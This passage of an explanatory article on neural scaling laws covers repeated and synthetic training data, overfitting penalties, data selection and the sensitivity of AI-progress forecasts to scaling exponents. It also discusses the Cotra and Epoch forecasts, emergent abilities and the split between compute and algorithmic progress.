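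Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also fails at the other end of the curve. With only 1,000 training tokens, the refitted version predicts a loss above 160, although guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) replaces it with a formula that levels off at the loss of an uninformed guess at one end and at the irreducible loss at the other, and follows a power law only in between. When used to predict runs with more compute and more data than those in the fit, the new formula had the smallest errors on all five published sets of language-model results.

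### When developers repeat the data

In the theory, D counts distinct examples. A second pass over the same text adds no new points to the data manifold, so an unseen example is no closer to its nearest training example than before. Repetition can still help, because a network rarely learns everything from its examples in one pass. Bahri and colleagues trained their larger image networks for the number of steps in 200 passes over the full dataset.

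Developers of language models have mostly used each text about once, so the number of tokens seen was about the same as the number of distinct tokens. As compute grows faster than the supply of text, developers repeat text, and the number of tokens seen exceeds the number of distinct tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that the value of repeated text decays exponentially, with each further pass worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction were 90%, for example, any number of passes together would be worth less than ten times the first.

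Too many passes can also do harm, because the network starts to memorize its training text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. With R passes over D distinct tokens, the loss is:

L = E + A/P^α_P + B/(DR)^α_D + c(R − 1)^δ · (P/D^γ)^κ

The last term is the penalty, and c, δ, γ and κ are constants fitted to experiments. The penalty is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes or a larger model, and shrinks with more distinct text.

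*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects an extrapolation. The researchers trained language models on a fixed set of 100 million web tokens. With a recipe based on Lovelace and colleagues' work, the loss reached its lowest point, 3.35, at about 10^19 operations. More compute then raised the loss, because it has to go into a larger model or more passes over the data, and both increase the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues had tested their recipe only at budgets where the loss was still falling, so they did not notice that it later rises.

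Developers can always decline to spend the extra compute, so in practice the loss would stop falling, not rise. Baron and colleagues delayed even that with two changes:

- **Stronger weight decay.** Weight decay pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training, which discourages memorization. Earlier recipes used the same strength at every scale. Baron and colleagues found that the best strength grows by a factor of about 1.6 when the number of passes doubles, and about 1.3 when the number of parameters doubles.
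- **Ensembling.** They trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

With both changes, the loss was 3.27 at 10^19 operations and under 3.20 at 10^20, 12 times the largest budget used in the fit. With stronger weight decay alone, the loss still eventually turned upward.

Averaging the predictions of M independent networks divides their variance by M, so two networks should capture about half of the possible gain from ensembling and ten about 90%. The same reasoning underlies the variance-limited regime, and it implies another floor, which adding networks cannot lower. Baron and colleagues' recipe approaches this floor at large budgets because the best model size and number of passes level off and most of the extra compute goes into more networks.

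The follow-up article *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates the law to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, where it gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. But Vegesna and colleagues' largest dataset had 400 million tokens and their largest budget was 10^20 operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 12,500 in data and a billion in compute. Because such fits are so sensitive, the conclusion that models should have more parameters than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives is much more credible than the factor of 7,000.

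Researchers also have no agreed formula for repeated data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding separate terms for model size and data is wrong once text repeats, because the two interact. A formula that couples them fitted their experiments substantially better. They also tried masking random parts of the training text, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct data.

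These formulas describe overfitting but don't explain it, and neither does the argument from the data manifold. Its theorem for data assumes that the network matches the true function at every training example. Text is too noisy for this assumption, because a sentence can continue in many ways and the training set usually contains just one of them. A network that learns to predict that one continuation with certainty has memorized a chance outcome, which makes it worse on new text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the need for a theory of repeated passes urgent and says that no rigorous analysis of scaling laws covers transformers.

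### When developers select or generate the data

The theory also assumes that training examples are a random sample. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues showed that selecting the examples can make error fall faster than a power law. In a simple model of classification, error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if they were selected using a good measure of difficulty. The best strategy was to keep the hard examples when data were plentiful and the easy ones when data were scarce. Image networks trained on selected photographs also improved faster than a power law.

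The manifold picture does not predict this. Even if a developer could space D examples evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the distance between neighbors would still shrink as D^(-1/d), so the constant would improve but the exponent would not change. Sorscher and colleagues' method works because some examples are more informative than others. In classification, examples near the boundary between two classes show where it lies, while those far from it add little. How much a language model could gain this way depends on whether developers can identify the most useful text without much compute.

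Developers can also use other sources of data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mentions synthetic data as an alternative to repeating text, and cites a 2025 finding that good text in one language can partly substitute for scarce text in another. Both change the distribution of the training data, so an exponent measured on the original text may no longer apply.

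The theory's reasoning suggests that training on synthetic text puts a floor under a model's loss on human text. If one model writes all the training text for another, the second learns the first one's version of the language, including its errors. More text brings the second model closer to that version, but not to human writing, so its loss on human text stops falling at a level set by the first model's errors. Developers can lower this floor by checking the text against something outside the model, for example by running generated code and discarding what fails.

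## What can a forecaster of AI progress take from the theory?

Bahri and colleagues discuss forecasting only in the closing discussion of the 2021 version of the theory. They write that scaling exponents let researchers estimate the gains from more data, parameters or compute, although constant-factor improvements take orders of magnitude more scale. They also suggest a stricter standard that counts progress as truly non-trivial only if it is progress "modulo scale", meaning better performance across different tasks that does not simply extrapolate existing behavior.

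By that standard, a developer has made no real progress if they train an old design with a thousand times the compute and get the loss the curve predicted, no matter how useful the model is. Their own example of surprising behavior, OpenAI's GPT-3, is harder to classify. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Its design was close to GPT-2's, so much of the change came from scale, but the loss curves had not predicted the ability.

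Neither these remarks nor the papers and talks on Bahri's website contain a forecast of AI progress. In 2023, Bahri still saw no "prescriptive" theory of scaling. Such a theory could let a forecaster predict the scaling exponent for a new architecture or dataset before anyone trained a model with it. In a 2025 talk, Bahri presented new scaling laws for models that learn their own representations, but the abstract contains no forecast.

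Alignment researchers took an early interest in the theory. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah called the work "a solid attack on a theory of scaling". He thought that any theory of scaling has to assume something about how simple the world is, and that low-dimensional data was a natural place to start, though he did not expect it to capture everything. His main doubt was whether results from teacher-student experiments would carry over to real tasks. He found the evidence from real data less clean but still supportive. The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* favored the resolution-limited regime as a picture for forecasting capabilities, which goes beyond the theory because the theory predicts only loss.

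### How sensitive a forecast is to the exponent

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the reducible loss will halve. If the exponent for training compute is 0.05, halving the loss takes about 1,000,000 (2^20) times as much compute. If the exponent is 0.06, it takes about 100,000 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study gave two estimates almost that far apart, 0.050 and 0.057, depending on whether they adjusted for the batch size used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, which includes the irreducible loss, implies an exponent of about 0.15.

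Dates are less sensitive than compute requirements as long as compute grows exponentially. The table assumes that compute grows fourfold each year. In the last column, algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed for a given loss sixfold each year.

| Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Years from compute growth alone | Years with algorithmic progress as well |
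|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.06 | about 100,000 times | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The first two rows differ tenfold in compute, which amounts to 20 months in the third column and nine months in the fourth. If compute doubled only every two years, the gap would be almost seven years. An error in the exponent therefore matters most when a forecaster expects investment to slow down.

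The exponent also determines how much compute an algorithmic improvement is worth. Suppose a new training method cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale. Without it, a developer would need about 8 times the compute to get the same reduction if the exponent is 0.05, but only about twice the compute if it is 0.15. A forecaster who uses too small an exponent will therefore overstate algorithmic progress, even if they measure the improvement in loss correctly.

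### Two forecasts based on scaling laws

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain as a rough guide to the size of a model that could transform the economy, then used a scaling law to estimate how much training data a model of that size would need. From these two figures Cotra calculated the training compute, and used trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when someone could afford it. The median estimate was around 2050. In a 2022 update Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research, now seemed sufficient.

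The scaling exponent in that calculation, which is different from α, measures how fast the data must grow with the model. Cotra set it at about 0.8, so a model with 1,000 times the parameters needs about 250 times the data. Under a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', the best dataset size for a given compute budget grows as P^(α_P/α_D). If both exponents are 4/d, as in Bahri and colleagues' theory, their ratio is 1 for any d, and the data should grow in proportion to the model.

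This prediction fits the evidence better than the one for the exponents themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives a ratio of 0.95, although Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments on real text give about 1.2. Replacing 0.8 with 1 in the example above quadruples the data needed, and therefore the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delays the forecast by one year.

The research group Epoch AI published a forecast in 2023 that depends on α more directly. In the "Direct Approach", Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge, who knows the distributions of both human and model text, gains evidence from each token of human text equal, on average, to the model's reducible loss. Odds of 100 to 1 require about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100), so the judge needs about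 46 tokens if the reducible loss is 0.1 and about 460 if it is 0.01.

Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that real judges are slower than the ideal judge. They reasoned that a model whose writing passes for human over the length of a scientific paper, for example, could do the work of writing one. This gives an upper limit on the compute required, because a model might do the work well without imitating people so closely.

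To stay undetected for 100 times as long, a model needs a reducible loss 100 times smaller. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which Barnett and Besiroglu used, that takes about 10^13 times the compute. Under Besiroglu's later refit of the same experiments, it takes about 1.6 × 10^11 times the compute, or about 65 times less.

### From loss to capability

Most forecasts of AI progress are about what systems can do, and abilities can change suddenly while loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, stayed near chance in smaller models and rose sharply in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of this came from the scoring, which can turn a steady rise in accuracy per token into a jump in the score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right.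 A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

A forecaster who can measure accuracy per token in small models can use the scoring explanation to predict the jump. The jump still matters just as much to users, who usually need the whole answer to be right.

Some jumps may be real but too small to see in the loss. Michaud and colleagues designed their model of separate skills to explain both smooth loss curves and sudden abilities. In their model, a network learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.000002, too little to notice on the curve, even though the network has gained a new ability. To predict which ability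 comes next, a forecaster would need to know how often each skill is useful, which can't be read from the total loss.

Researchers can also predict benchmark scores directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to do this for tasks in which a model must write out a solution and gets k attempts. The first predicts scores from training compute, the second from the number of parameters and training tokens, and the third from the probability that the model assigns to a correct reference solution. This probability is in effect a loss measured on the task.

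The constants in the third law were stable over about five orders of magnitude of scale, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for the other two. But the three laws predicted scores about equally well. Compute was a slightly worse predictor when k was small, and the reference solutions were slightly worse when k was large. Stable constants help someone extrapolate from small models, but the forecaster still has to predict how the probability of a correct solution will grow.

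Developers now usually train a model with reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text, rewarding it for successful answers. This can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text, and may even increase that loss. Bahri and colleagues' theory does not cover this stage.

### Whether covariance is enough

Another objection is that the power law reflects too simple a property of the data to explain abilities. A dataset's covariance measures how strongly each pair of features varies together. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that scaling laws come from covariance, because its eigenvalues fall off as a power law in real datasets and networks learn them progressively. Millidge adds that artificial datasets with other covariance structures produce very different scaling laws.

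Some alignment researchers also conclude that if covariance alone produces the scaling curve, the curve cannot explain why language models can reason or write programs. They argue that one could generate data with the same covariance spectrum as natural language but none of its meaning. A large model trained on this data would show the usual scaling curve and become excellent at predicting the data, without acquiring anything people would call intelligence.

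In Bahri and colleagues' linear model, the data's covariance determines the scaling exponent because the kernel spectrum is the spectrum of the covariance. In Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for language, α_D = γ/(2β), only β comes from correlations between pairs of tokens. The other exponent, γ, measures how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and covariance does not determine it.

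If two bits are random and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, every pair among the three is uncorrelated, just as in three independent coin flips. But the first two bits determine the third, which isn't true of independent flips. Similarly, two texts could have the same pair correlations but different values of γ, and the formula would then give them different scaling exponents.

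A forecaster can't infer from a power law alone that a model is acquiring useful abilities. Barkeshli and colleagues also found a power law when they trained models on random walks, which contain no meaning. Falling loss is informative about language models because of the content of their training text, since predicting the next line of a proof or a program well often requires some grasp of the subject.

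### Algorithmic progress and current forecasts

The forecasts of 2020 and 2023 focused on compute and treated algorithmic progress as a way to need less of it. Such savings resemble, but are not the same as, the progress "modulo scale" that Bahri and colleagues had in mind in 2021. A method that matches an old model's performance with a sixth of the compute is a real advance at a fixed scale, but it may lead only to abilities that developers could have reached by using six times as much compute.

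Cotra's report assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, a three- to sixfold saving over five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would make the saving nearly 7,800-fold if that rate lasted five years. The two figures rest on different measures of performance, but they differ by more than a thousandfold, far more than the tenfold gap between exponents of 0.05 and 0.06.

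Ho and colleagues' method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, without using loss. It fits both so that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, and it still works after an old benchmark becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks this way.

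A forecaster can extend the trend in the best score without knowing any scaling exponent, but has no theory of why the trend should continue. It has already changed once. Epoch found that the best score began to rise faster in 2024.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around a feedback loop in which better models find better algorithms, which produce better models. Bahri and colleagues' theory describes what happens when a developer scales up a given method. It has no term for how fast researchers replace that method, so it neither supports nor rules out the loop.

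The case for compute is still strong, because researchers need it to find and test new algorithms. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

Compute also accounts for a large share of the improvement in at least one measure of practical value. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with different models. Each year of progress in frontier models cut the time they took by roughly 8%, and the paper attributes about 56% of that reduction to training compute and 44% to algorithms. The quality of the models' own output rose with compute, but the quality of what people produced with the models' help stayed flat. Users seemed to revise the output toward their own usual standard. Even an accurate forecast of capability can therefore overstate the effect on work,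 at least while people control the final product.

Any such split between compute and algorithms is also somewhat artificial, because some methods, such as Chen and colleagues' way of growing a model during training, work better at larger scales. A laboratory that tested this method only at a small scale would underestimate it. If a laboratory adopted it while scaling up, it would record part of the benefit of scale as algorithmic progress. To project a new method's benefit, a forecaster therefore needs measurements at several scales to tell whether the method improves the constant k or the exponent α.
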